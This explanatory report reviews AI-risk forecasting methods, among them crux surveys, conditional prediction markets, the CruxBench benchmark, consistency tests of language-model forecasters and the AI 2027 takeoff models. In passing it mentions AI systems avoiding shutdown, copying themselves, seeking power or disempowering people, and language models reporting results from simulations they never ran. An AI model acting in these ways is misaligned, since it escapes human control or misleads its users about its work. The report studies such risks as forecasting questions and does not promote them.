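These answers also distort the average *relative risk*, P(U|C)/P(U), which is the same ratio as the cross-impact multiplier. For the lockout the average is 13.4, but one person's ratio was 100 and the others averaged about 1. The ratio can't exceed 1/P(C), which is about 6 if a lockout has a 16% chance, the superforecasters' average. No single forecaster could coherently give both a relative risk of 13.4 and a 16% chance of a lockout, even though each person's own answers passed the researchers' check.

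McCaslin and colleagues defend using the mean by arguing that an outlier in a tiny sample may represent a real faction in a larger population. That would be more convincing if the outlier's view had been stable. In the one-minute round about two months earlier, the same person's answers gave the identically worded lockout question a score of 1.8%. The pathogen question's score, in contrast, fell from 43% to 1.2%, but its wording had changed.

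Across all the 2030 questions, the superforecasters' quick and careful ratings had a correlation of 0.03. For the later questions it was 0.99, but this seems to be mainly because one person rated the question about a million deaths very highly both times. That question had failed the first screen, and the researchers added it back for the supplementary survey. The screen ranked questions by the superforecasters' median rating, which one high rating barely affects, while the final results use the mean.

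The screen did worse for the experts. The rankings of the 2030 questions by the colleagues standing in for them had a strong negative correlation with the experts' own ratings. Two low-ranked questions were included as a check, and one of them, about AI making purchases, came second among the experts' 2030 questions. Some of the discarded questions might therefore have been more informative to the experts than those that were kept.

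No difference between two individual questions was statistically significant in either group, so the ranking in the table is best treated as a list of suggestions. No one has tested whether the forecasters would change their minds as they predicted. McCaslin and colleagues propose asking them again once the answers to the 2030 questions are known.

### Four events at once

The sixteen-combination survey is the best evidence available on how forecasters think several AI events act together. It covered four events: the lockout, the feasible pathogens, the million deaths with an inadequate response, and the shutdown of a power-seeking AI. Each of the seven superforecasters entered a probability in a spreadsheet for every combination, from none of the events to all four. McCaslin and colleagues made sure the probabilities summed to 100% and showed each forecaster the overall extinction risk their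 answers implied. Because the forecasters gave the joint distribution directly, the survey avoided the incoherence that can arise when people judge pairs of events separately.

| What happens | Risk compared with the baseline | Risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| None of the four events | 0.3 times | about 0.3% |
| Baseline, averaged over all combinations | 1 | 0.94% |
| Pathogens and a million deaths, with or without the others | 6.6 times | 6.21% |
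| All four events | 10.7 times | about 10% |

The superforecasters gave a 2.82% chance that both the pathogen question and the question about a million deaths would resolve yes. They put the risk in those futures at 6.21%, so those futures account for nearly a fifth of the total risk.

Suppose a forecaster had only the separate ratings from the earlier surveys and used them to estimate the risk of extinction if all four events happened. The average relative risks were 13.4 for the lockout, 1.9 for the pathogens, 23.2 for the million deaths and 2.4 for the shutdown. Their product is about 1,400, and multiplying that by the earlier baseline of 0.25% gives a probability of extinction of about 350%, which is impossible.

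To see when multiplying is allowed, take two events A and B. By the definition of conditional probability,

P(U|A and B)/P(U) = P(A and B|U)/P(A and B).

The right-hand side equals the product of the two separate relative risks if A and B are independent both overall and given U. The four events in the survey are very unlikely to meet both conditions. An AI that kills a million people may well have sought power first, and cheap pathogens would give it one way to kill them. Once a forecaster knows about the deaths, learning about the power-seeking changes their forecast of U less than it would have on its own.

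An invented example shows how large the error can get. Suppose there is a 10% chance that advanced AI is very hard to control. The risk of extinction is 9.1% if it is and 0.1% if it isn't, or 1% overall. Each of four warning signs has a 50% chance of appearing if AI is very hard to control and a 5% chance otherwise. In either case, the signs are independent of one another, and they matter only as evidence of which case holds.

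| Warning signs seen | True relative risk | Product of the separate relative risks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 8.4 | 23 |
| 3 | 9.0 | 113 |
| 4 | 9.1 | about 550 |

After two signs, the forecaster is fairly sure that AI is hard to control, so the others can hardly raise her estimate. Multiplying counts the same discovery four times. Ignoring a shared cause made the risk look too small in the last section's coordination example, but here it makes the risk look far too large because the forecaster is treating the events as separate pieces of evidence.

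The gap between 1,400 and 10.7 reflects changes in the superforecasters' views over time as well as overlap. They gave their main ratings in July 2023 and judged the combinations between February and May 2024. In between, one of them went from 1% to 4.2% and another from 0.1% to 0.4%. McCaslin and colleagues think these changes could be due to events in those months or to thinking through the combinations.

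They also averaged the single events and the combinations differently. For the single events, they calculated each person's relative risk and then took the mean, so one answer of 100 raised the mean greatly. For the combinations, they averaged the probabilities first and then divided, which gives most weight to whoever has the highest baseline. The forecaster at 4.2% contributes at least about three quarters of the group's total risk. For a more typical superforecaster, the relative risk of a single event was between 1 and 1.5, and four factors of 1.5 multiply to only about 5, so that person's product may not be too high.

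The spreadsheets have the data for a cleaner test. From one person's sixteen answers, anyone can calculate the relative risk of each event alone, each pair and each triple, using answers from the same day and the same baseline. Comparing these would show how much the events overlap and whether three of them together have an effect that their pairs don't explain. With seven people and such small probabilities, the result would still be rough.

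Asking about every combination is practical only for a few events. Forecasters could do it for the four or five that matter most, and rate events separately only to choose which ones to include.

### Why good cruxes did not settle the disagreement

The institute also tried to find cruxes that would bring opposing sides closer together. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. In April and May 2023, eleven people concerned about AI and eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Rosenberg and Karger (2025) published the work in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

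The ultimate question here was whether an existential catastrophe, which includes a permanent collapse of civilisation as well as extinction, would occur by 2100. The concerned group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many of those who changed their forecasts said the debate wasn't the reason. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap between the groups, since each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

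One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The sceptics would take such a demonstration more seriously than a theoretical argument, and the concerned group would be reassured if several more years passed without one. Yet for the median pair of opponents, Rosenberg and colleagues expect learning the answer to narrow the gap only from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points, or by about 5%.

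This measure differs from VOI because both sides can learn a lot from a crux without moving closer together. Suppose two forecasters both give a crux a 50% chance of happening. One is at 20% and would move to 30% if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. The other is at 1% and would move to 2% or 0%. The gap between them starts at 19 points and becomes either 28 or 10, which averages 19. In general, the expected gap can't shrink if both forecasters give the crux the same probability, because each person's possible future estimates must average out to their current one.

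We should therefore expect a crux to reduce a disagreement only if the two sides disagree about whether it will happen. In the earlier example, the gap between the two experts' forecasts of human-level AI, 58% and 22%, came entirely from their disagreement about whether current methods are enough, so learning the answer would remove it. The participants here seem to have been in nearly the opposite position. In the earlier tournament, experts and superforecasters often agreed about the next few years of AI but were far apart on extinction, and Rosenberg and colleagues found that events by 2030 explained little of the disagreement in the new project too.

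The two groups were closer on longer horizons. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. Their median probabilities for at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within a thousand years, such as a halving of the population, were 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450, a disagreement that a crux with an answer by 2030 can do little to settle.

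A question can score low and still be a useful crux. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned participant whose forecast is 25%. She sees a 20% chance of an event that would lower her forecast to 6.2% if it happened and raise it to 29.7% if it didn't. Most people would call that a major change of mind, but it scores only about 5% of the maximum VOI. At least half of each group had a question that scored between 5% and 10% or higher.

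Several such questions might add up to much more, or they might overlap, as in the example of the warning signs. The Forecasting Research Institute says it doesn't know how strongly the cruxes in this project depend on one another, or how participants would respond to several of them together. The sixteen-combination survey was a first attempt to find out, but it included only sceptics and not the concerned experts, whose forecasts contain most of the risk.

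### The cruxes on public platforms

After the study, the institute put its ultimate question and four of its cruxes on two public platforms. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) also includes four *conditional pairs*, in which forecasters give the probability of extinction if a crux happens and if it doesn't. In October 2025, the community forecast for the ultimate question, *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000 individuals?* (lbiii, 2024), was 2%, based on 76 forecasters. This was eight times the superforecasters' average in the main survey and about an eighth of the experts'. In January 2025, the forecast for the lockout was 7.9% on Metaculus' *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?*, but only 16 people had made a forecast.

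The equivalent pairs on Manifold's *Conditional on the following events* had these values in May 2026, apparently from only two traders:

| Crux | Extinction if it happens | Extinction if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| An inadequate response to an AI catastrophe | 66% | 4% |
| Shutdown of a power-seeking AI by 2050 | 45% | 13% |
| Lockout by 2030 | 34% | 8% |
| Deep-learning revenue doubles every two years | 13% | 5% |

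These figures can't all be right, because the overall probability of extinction is a weighted average of the two figures in each pair and so must lie between them. The shutdown pair implies a probability of at least 13%, and the revenue pair implies at most 13%. Both can hold only if it is exactly 13%, which would require the traders to be certain that no such shutdown will happen and that revenue will keep doubling. But Manifold's *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down due to exhibiting power-seeking behavior?* gave the shutdown a 66% chance in May 2025, which, combined with the shutdown pair, implies a 34% risk of extinction. Manifold's *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* gave the lockout a 34% chance in December 2025, which, combined with the lockout pair, implies a 17% risk.

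Traders normally correct such contradictions because they can profit from doing so. They have little incentive to do that here, since the questions stay open until 2100 and nobody who bets on extinction can expect to be paid. With only two traders, the figures are also closer to two personal opinions than to a market forecast.

The first pair also means something different on Manifold than it did in the study. In the study, the alternative to a catastrophe with an inadequate response included every future without a catastrophe, whereas on Manifold it is a catastrophe with an *adequate* response. The difference between 66% and 4% therefore shows how much the traders think the response matters once a catastrophe has happened, which may be more useful for a government to know. But neither figure covers a world without a catastrophe, so nobody can use the pair to calculate the VOI of the original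 question.

### Comparing whole models

In all these surveys, everyone rates the same list of cruxes. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, an essay based on work with Rajashree Agrawal, proposes letting forecasters build their own graphs and then compare them.

An expert might start by putting the ultimate question at 10%. She then picks a related event and estimates its probability, and the probability of the ultimate question with and without it. If these three numbers imply an overall figure of 13%, she has to decide which of her estimates to change. Repeating this for other events and their causes turns her vague view into a network of probabilities. A second forecaster can fill in her network with his own numbers, and she can do the same with his. This lets them see whether they disagree about the probability of an event, its effect, or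 which events belong in the model.

The essay illustrates this with two people. Arjun has a general idea of how competent institutions are and applies it to every crisis. Bernice judges the government's effectiveness separately for each one. Arjun takes a good response to one crisis as strong evidence about the next, so he would gain little from a second question about responses, while Bernice wants both answers. Rating each crux separately could miss this difference completely. In the example of the warning signs, two forecasters could agree that each sign alone multiplies the risk by 4.8, but after two signs one would multiply it by 8.4 and the other by 23.

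The proposal scores cruxes with much the same formula as the institute, but it allows incoherent answers and treats them as informative, on the reasoning that an event must matter if thinking about it changed the expert's mind. But thinking about an event can change her mind even if she would learn nothing from its outcome. Suppose she starts at 10%, considers an event that turns out to be irrelevant, and now says 13% whether or not it happens. The formula gives the event about 1.4% of the maximum VOI, more than all but four of the 23 questions the superforecasters rated. It would be better to have her settle on one overall probability before calculating the score.

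The essay also bans cruxes that overlap with the ultimate question, such as "extinction happens and so does something else". The superforecasters' top question, about AI killing over a million people, doesn't break this rule, but it is close enough to the final outcome that its high score is unsurprising. By the time it was answered, people might be able to do little with the answer, and neither formula scores a question higher for giving an early warning.

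Building such graphs takes even more expert time than the institute's interviews, and language models might help by suggesting cruxes. The essay reports a small test at Manifest 2023, an event for forecasters. Half the participants wrote cruxes for hard questions, such as what share of married couples will be same-sex couples in 2050. The other half rated these together with cruxes from a version of GPT-3.5 trained for the task, without knowing which were which. On average, they found the model's cruxes more informative.

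## CruxBench: can language models find the events that matter?

The Forecasting Research Institute's study of cruxes relied on how much forecasters *expected* to learn from an event. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) had eight language models propose events and measured how far a prediction market moved when the outcomes became known. The three strongest models did slightly better than a random choice of moment. The benchmark covers how each crux bears on one ultimate question, but not how cruxes bear on one another. Other researchers have tested whether models' probabilities for linked events are consistent. The probabilities often conflict when a model gets the questions one at a time, but much less when it sees them together.

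### How the benchmark works

The ultimate questions come from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. The price of a bet on "yes" serves as the market's probability. Each test has four steps:

1. A model reads up to ten news articles about the question and proposes one crux that should resolve within a window of at most 30 days. It can't search the web.
2. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, searches the news to find out whether the crux happened and when. Claude Sonnet 5 checks the time.
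3. A program averages the market price over the 24 hours before that time and the 24 hours after it.
4. The score is the size of the move between the two averages, using the same divergence as the expert study but measured in bits. Going from 50% to certainty is worth one bit.

A crux that the second model can't resolve scores zero. Depending on the model, 86% to 95% of cruxes were clear enough to resolve, more than the vague ideas in the expert interviews might suggest. People checked a sample of about 20 cruxes per model and agreed with the second model's outcome and date in 92.6% of cases.

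Dai and colleagues started with 108,101 markets and kept 293. They removed markets on sports, cryptocurrency and the weather, markets with little trading, and periods in which the price stayed near 0% or 100%.

### Why only the average counts

VOI averages over both outcomes of a crux, but a market shows the update only for the outcome that happens. There is usually no market on the crux itself, so its probability is unknown too.

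Suppose the market puts an ultimate question at 30%. A crux has a 25% chance of happening, and if it happens, the price would rise to 60%. Otherwise the price would fall to 20%.

| Outcome of the crux | Chance | Size of the update (bits) | Fall in entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happens | 25% | 0.277 | −0.090 |
| Doesn't happen | 75% | 0.037 | 0.159 |
| Weighted average | | 0.097 | 0.097 |

The VOI is 0.097 bits, but the benchmark would record either 0.277 or 0.037. Over many such cruxes, a quarter would score 0.277 and the rest 0.037, so the average would approach 0.097. Estimating the VOI of a model's cruxes therefore requires averaging their scores.

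This works only if events happen about as often as the market expects. Dai and colleagues checked one consequence of that assumption and found that, at every price level, the average price after a crux resolved was within one percentage point of the average price before.

The last column shows another valid estimate, based on how much the market's uncertainty falls. It can be negative, as it is here when the crux happens and the price moves closer to 50%. Dai and colleagues preferred the size of the update, which is never negative and varied less in most of their simulations.

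### What the models found

| Source of the crux | Average update (bits) | 95% interval | Average fall in entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.016 | 0.009 to 0.023 | 0.017 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.014 | 0.007 to 0.020 | 0.011 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.013 | 0.007 to 0.019 | 0.009 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.012 | 0.003 to 0.020 | 0.014 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.012 | 0.005 to 0.018 | 0.007 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.010 | 0.005 to 0.016 | 0.009 |
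| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.010 | 0.005 to 0.015 | 0.010 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.009 | 0.005 to 0.013 | 0.011 |
| Random moment | 0.007 | 0.006 to 0.009 | 0.009 |
| Best moment in hindsight | 0.129 | 0.100 to 0.157 | 0.199 |

For a market at 50%, an update of 0.016 bits moves the probability to about 57%, and an update of 0.007 bits moves it to about 55%. The best moment in hindsight corresponds to a move to about 71%, but no model could be expected to find it, because the largest move often follows news that nobody foresaw.

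Only the top three models beat the random moment by a statistically significant margin. Dai and colleagues didn't correct for running eight tests, and with a standard (Bonferroni) correction, the results for Gemini and GPT-5.4 would no longer be significant. The ranking is even less reliable, because the two estimates should agree in a large enough sample but here they rank the models differently. By the fall in entropy, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which has the oldest training data, comes fourth and GPT-5.4 comes sixth.

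A few large moves strongly affect the averages. One question was whether NewJeans, a pop group in a contract dispute with its label, would perform again in 2025. GPT-5.4's crux was whether the two sides would announce talks about restarting the group's activities. It scored 0.502 bits when news of the group's return came in November, about 13% of the model's total score over all 293 questions. Claude Opus 4.6's crux was whether the group would appeal a court ruling, and it scored 0.054 bits.

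Across the eight models, the main score correlated at 0.90 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 benchmarks. This is stronger evidence that more capable models generally find better cruxes than it is for any one model's place in the table.

Dai and colleagues also tested whether the cruxes help other forecasters. They gave three smaller models the same news articles and asked for a probability, both with and without showing them a crux and its outcome. They measured accuracy with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Seeing Opus 4.6's cruxes and their outcomes improved the smaller models' score from 0.198 to 0.176.

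Some improvement is unsurprising, since the forecasters were getting information from the future. The correlation of 0.65 between a model's score and how much its cruxes helped is more informative. GPT-5.4 was an exception, with cruxes that helped only a little. Many of its high-scoring cruxes were about announcements or stated intentions, which can move a price without being strong evidence of the final outcome.

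In the paper's appendix, cruxes came true in 32.4% of cases where the answer to the ultimate question was yes and in 29.5% of cases where it was no, a difference that could be due to chance. This result looks much worse for the models, but the comparison is too harsh because it assumes that a "yes" on the crux always makes a "yes" on the ultimate question more likely. If a "yes" on some cruxes makes a "no" more likely, the two percentages could be equal even though every crux is informative.

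### How wording changed a score

In October 2025, thieves stole jewels from the Louvre, and traders bet on whether any of the jewels would be returned by 31 December. Claude Opus 4.6's crux was whether French police would identify or arrest a suspect. DeepSeek V3.1's crux was whether a suspect would be arrested *and* charged. When the authorities announced two arrests on 25 October, the market price rose from about 24% to 43%, and Opus 4.6's crux scored 0.135 bits. The charges came four days later, by which time traders had largely allowed for them, and DeepSeek V3.1's crux scored 0.002 bits.

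The stricter crux may have been nearly as useful to someone choosing questions before the arrests, because anyone who learned of the charges would also have learned of the arrests. The benchmark counts only information that reaches the market around the time a crux resolves. This favours early warnings, which the expert study's score did not, but ignores information that had already reached the market.

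Such differences in wording are common. Among pairs of very similar cruxes from different models, 24% had different outcomes. When both cruxes in a pair included a numerical threshold, the thresholds differed 84% of the time.

### What the benchmark can't measure

A price can move for reasons unrelated to the crux. Averaging over many questions reduces this noise, but 64.2% of the cruxes resolved "no" because the window closed without the event. Prices hardly move on such days, since traders have had weeks to adjust as the event became less likely. About a third of the cruxes therefore probably produce most of the score. This needn't bias the average, because the earlier drift makes the jump larger if the crux does happen. In the example above, if the price had already drifted from 30% to 20% before the crux happened, the jump to 60% would score 0.551 bits instead of 0.277.

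For scenario forecasts, the larger gap is that CruxBench doesn't measure overlap between cruxes. Each model proposes one crux per question, so finding two that complement each other earns no credit. Market prices could help because they already reflect earlier news. DeepSeek's 0.002 bits, for example, is roughly what the charges added once traders knew about the arrests. A benchmark could ask for several cruxes and add up the successive price moves, counting an event only once if it resolved more than one crux. On average, the total would measure what the cruxes reveal together, without anyone having to judge how they depend on one another.

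The questions are also general, not about AI in particular. The method needs busy markets that settle within months, so it can't score cruxes for whether AI causes extinction by 2100. Because it uses past events, it suits only models whose training data ends before those events. Dai and colleagues excluded events before September 2025 for this reason and didn't test the strongest models of autumn 2026. A live version of the benchmark could include those models.

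### Whether forecasts of linked events cohere

A model that finds a good crux may still give contradictory probabilities for the crux and the ultimate question. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested models of that time against ten rules of probability, including the conditional rule that P(A) × P(B|A) must equal P(A and B).

They asked each question separately and counted a failure if the answers were at least as inconsistent as giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite. OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed the conditional rule in 41% of cases on questions from forecasting platforms and in 66% on questions based on news articles. More than half the time, it failed even the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must sum to 100%.

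Models that broke the conditional rule less also forecast more accurately, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.71 on the two sets of questions. But when Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o mini's answers to fit one rule, its forecasts didn't reliably become more accurate or fit the other rules better. A forecaster can satisfy several of the rules by answering 50% to every question. As with the cross-impact matrix, a forecaster whose answers are coherent can still misjudge how one event depends on another.

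Later tests suggest that much of the incoherence comes from asking questions separately. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on a stock's next-day return. They divided the possible returns into four ranges and asked about all 14 events that these ranges can form, each in a separate session. They measured incoherence by the profit a gambler could guarantee by betting against the model's answers. This equals the smallest limit on the change to any one answer that still allows the whole set to be made coherent. It was 0.2 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and 20 points for Mistral Small 3.2. The models differed much less in accuracy.

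Most of the further experiments used only GPT-OSS-120B. Its answers became less coherent when the questions linked two stocks or several days, which is closer to what a scenario forecast requires. Irrelevant remarks in the prompt, such as the user's optimism about the stock, could increase the incoherence about tenfold. Averaging repeated answers helped little, because 95% of the answers were the same each time. Asking about all 14 events in one prompt removed nearly all the incoherence.

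Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) found a similar pattern in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, which tested three models on questions about politics, technology and other subjects. In separate chats, for most combinations of model and rule, the model's answers broke the rule in more than half the cases. Within one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for Gemma 4. This fits *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), where most models were highly consistent about the possible outcomes of a single event.

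These cases are easy, however, because four ranges of stock returns have only three free probabilities. A model that sees all 14 events can choose those three and calculate the probability of each event from them. Fourteen separate events in a forecast of AI have 16,383 free probabilities, and putting the questions in one prompt doesn't supply them.

Language models can do much of the calculation once someone has supplied the relations between events. Filbry and colleagues invented a set of proteins, stated all the relevant probabilities in the prompt and asked models to update on experimental results. Recent models with reasoning switched on were almost exact when a formula gave the answer. When no formula did, Gemini 2.5 Pro came close by writing and running a simulation. Models that couldn't run code sometimes reported results from simulations they had never run.

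Forecasts can also be repaired afterwards. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 write related versions of each question, including its opposite, the alternative outcomes, and stricter or looser thresholds. A forecasting system based on GPT-5.1 answered them separately, and a smaller model then read all the answers with their reasoning and revised them. Inconsistency fell by 82% to 90%, and the Brier score improved from 0.152 to 0.138.

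Without the reasoning, the Brier score improved by 2.7% instead of 9.3%, and moving the answers to the nearest coherent set improved it by only 2.8%. Yuan and colleagues trained the smaller model for accuracy as well as consistency, so the gain doesn't show that consistency by itself improves forecasts. The relations the method enforces all hold by definition, such as that a candidate who wins by 5% has also won by at least 1%. It can't represent relations that are a matter of judgement, such as whether an incident makes a pause more likely.

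## AI 2027 and the simulations behind it

A forecaster can also write out one sequence of events, giving each a date and a cause. Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors did this in AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025. It follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival DeepCent as AI systems take over AI research, and near the end it splits into two endings. Numerical forecasts on the same website use simulations to estimate when the main milestones will arrive. The story connects many kinds of events, but only along one path. The simulations cover many paths, but they mainly model how AI progress speeds up further research and leave out how companies and governments might respond by slowing down. That omission has mattered more since OpenAI's pauses in 2026.

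### The probability of one path

A long, detailed story is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. If it has 30 steps and each has a 90% chance given all the earlier ones, the whole story has a probability of 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. At 70% per step, it is about 1 in 44,000. The whole story also can't be more probable than any one of its details. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview with one of the co-authors, Lifland recalls giving one detail, the exact goal that an AI develops, a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%, and says any specific goal would be unlikely.

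This doesn't make superintelligence unlikely, because many other paths lead to it. Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of his six steps to estimate a risk, but readers of AI 2027 don't need to do the same, because its main value is in showing how one event might lead to another. An author who writes that automated research alarms a rival government has to decide who finds out, how, and what they can do about it. Reviewers can then object to a particular step, which is harder when the link between two events is only a number in a matrix.

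The story still covers few of the relations between its events. If it has fourteen events and each follows from the one before, it describes 13 of the 91 pairs. It also shows only what happens after an event, not what would have happened without it. Suppose an author writes a pause after an incident because she thinks a pause would then have a 40% chance. If a pause would also have a 40% chance without the incident, the incident doesn't affect the chance of a pause, but the story would read the same.

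The two endings partly solve this problem. They share the same past, but the leading developer slows down in one and races ahead in the other, so a reader can see what the authors think that decision would change. Doing the same for all fourteen events would take up to 16,384 stories.

Kokotajlo had written a detailed single-path scenario before, *What 2026 looks like* (2021), which the Centre for Future Generations contrasts with sets of branching scenarios. It anticipated some important developments, including the spread of chatbots, although Kokotajlo says in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) that it was "basically entirely intuition-based". So a detailed path can be useful without a mathematical model, but one good example doesn't show how often this works, because people are more likely to remember scenarios that proved accurate.

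### The first models and their critics

AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) estimated when AI companies would have a "superhuman coder", a system that could take over their programming. It used two methods. The time-horizon method extended the trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. The benchmarks-and-gaps method estimated when AI would reach the top score on a test of research engineering, then added time for the differences between the test and real work.

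These were Lifland's results:

| Forecast | Median | Lower and upper estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon, April 2025 | 2027 | 2025 to 2039 |
| Time horizon, updated in May 2025 | 2029 | 2026 to 2052 |
| Benchmarks and gaps, April 2025 | 2028 | 2025 to after 2050 |
| Benchmarks and gaps, updated in May 2025 | 2030 | 2026 to 2095 |
| Overall judgement, April 2025 | 2030 | 2026 to after 2050 |

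In the story, the superhuman coder arrives in 2027. This was one of the most likely single years in every model, but earlier than Lifland's overall median. The authors worked on the story and the models for months, revising each in light of the other, rather than deriving the story from the models. The original date came from one author's own estimate.

*A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, by the blogger titotal, examined both methods. The overall judgement in AI 2027 also included a subjective adjustment for geopolitics and the economy, which titotal didn't discuss because the forecasters had published no details. This is a large gap for anyone interested in how events depend on one another, because a single adjustment covers both a war over Taiwan and a recession, which could affect AI progress in very different ways. The adjustment accounts for at least part of the two-year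 difference between Lifland's benchmarks-and-gaps median and his overall median.

The forecasters accepted several of titotal's criticisms. They agreed that a graph they had posted on social media didn't show a typical run of the model, and they dropped one of their arguments for accelerating growth.

That growth assumption matters a great deal. Suppose that AI can now complete one-hour tasks, that this length doubles in six months, and that the superhuman coder needs a horizon of 4,096 hours, or about two working years. That takes 12 doublings. At a constant pace they take 72 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, n doublings take

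6 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)/(1 − 0.9) = 60 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months,

which is 43 months for 12 doublings. Even infinitely many doublings would take only 60 months.

If AI could complete only tasks of 3.5 seconds, about a thousandth of an hour, it would need ten more doublings. These would add 60 months at a constant pace, but only 11 with accelerating growth. Critics objected that in the original model, too, a far less capable starting point hardly delayed the result.

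The reply was that the forecasters would have thought such strong acceleration much less likely if AI had started from a shorter horizon. That is reasonable, but it means the two inputs depend on each other. Anyone who changed the starting horizon in the simulation and left the chance of acceleration alone was testing a combination the forecasters didn't believe in.

### How progress feeds back into research

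The AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, released a new forecasting model with three stages in December 2025. The first stage ends with the *Automated Coder*, a system that can replace a company's entire programming staff. The second ends with a system that can also choose research directions and interpret experiments as well as the best human researcher, a skill the group calls *research taste*. In the third, AI systems improve themselves without needing human researchers, possibly until they far exceed humans at almost all mental work.

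The same formulas apply in all three stages. In simplified form, each short step of the simulation works like this:

1. Human programmers and AI systems together supply a certain amount of coding work.
2. That work, along with the available computing power, determines how many experiments the company can run.
3. Research taste determines how much the company learns from each experiment.
4. The results make AI software more efficient, though ideas become harder to find as research advances.
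5. More efficient software and more computing power for training produce more capable AI, which supplies more coding work and better research taste in the next step.

To see how much this loop can matter, suppose a company makes one unit of progress per quarter without AI help, and each unit makes research 10% faster. In the table, "immediate feedback" means that progress in one quarter speeds up research in the next, and "delayed feedback" means that the speedup comes one quarter later than that.

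| | Total after one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Immediate feedback | 4.7 | 12.9 | 43.5 |
| Delayed feedback | 4.3 | 10.9 | 24.1 |

The three cases are so close during the first year that ordinary measurement error could hide the difference, but they are far apart by the end of the third. If each unit of progress also makes the next one take 10% more work, the two effects cancel and the company is back to one unit per quarter. The speed of a takeoff therefore depends heavily on whether AI's research ability improves faster than new ideas become harder to find.

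A better training method is of limited use until a company has trained a model with it, and the earlier version of the simulation ignored the time this takes. The August 2026 version includes this delay, which AI Futures Project says reduces the chance of a very fast takeoff. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which presents that version, warns in a footnote that there may be similar omissions nobody has thought of yet.

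Changing the strength of one relation can move the whole forecast by years. The December model predicted full automation of coding about three to five years later than the models behind AI 2027. AI Futures Project attributed the delay mainly to a lower estimate of how much partly automated research would speed up progress. Better modelling of this relation changed their views more than all the new data they had seen since April.

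### Repeating a graph for each period

A Bayesian network can't contain loops, so a forecaster can show this feedback only by including a separate copy of each factor for every period. AI progress in the first quarter then affects research speed in the second, which affects AI progress in the third.

A model that follows 14 yes-or-no factors over 12 quarters has 168 variables, one for each factor in each quarter. If each factor depends on two factors from the previous quarter, it needs four conditional probabilities, for a total of 56. If these probabilities stay the same from quarter to quarter, the forecaster only has to add the starting probabilities. If they change every quarter, the 11 transitions need 616 numbers.

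The AI Futures Project's simulation saves work in the same way, by using the same formulas at every step. Keeping the formulas fixed may be reasonable for modelling how experiments lead to better software. It would be much riskier for modelling politics, where one serious incident could permanently change how a government responds to the next.

### Estimating the strength of the loop

In August, the group added a simple way to predict the Automated Coder from *coding uplift*, which measures how much faster programmers work with AI. An uplift of 2 means they work twice as fast. The simple version assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate:

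months until the Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1)/(current uplift − 1)).

Kokotajlo's median estimates are a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. The result is 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which from August 2026 leads to May 2028. The table shows how other inputs change it:

| Current uplift | Doubling time | Uplift needed | Months until the Automated Coder |
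|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | 15 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | 33 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | 44 |

The uplift needed makes little difference. The current uplift matters much more, but the evidence for how large it is is weak. The AI Futures Project cites a METR study that found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought this was too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. An internal survey at the AI company Anthropic put the uplift at 4.

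People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, describes an earlier METR trial in which experienced programmers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved a lot since then, but the trial is a good reason to distrust estimates based on surveys.

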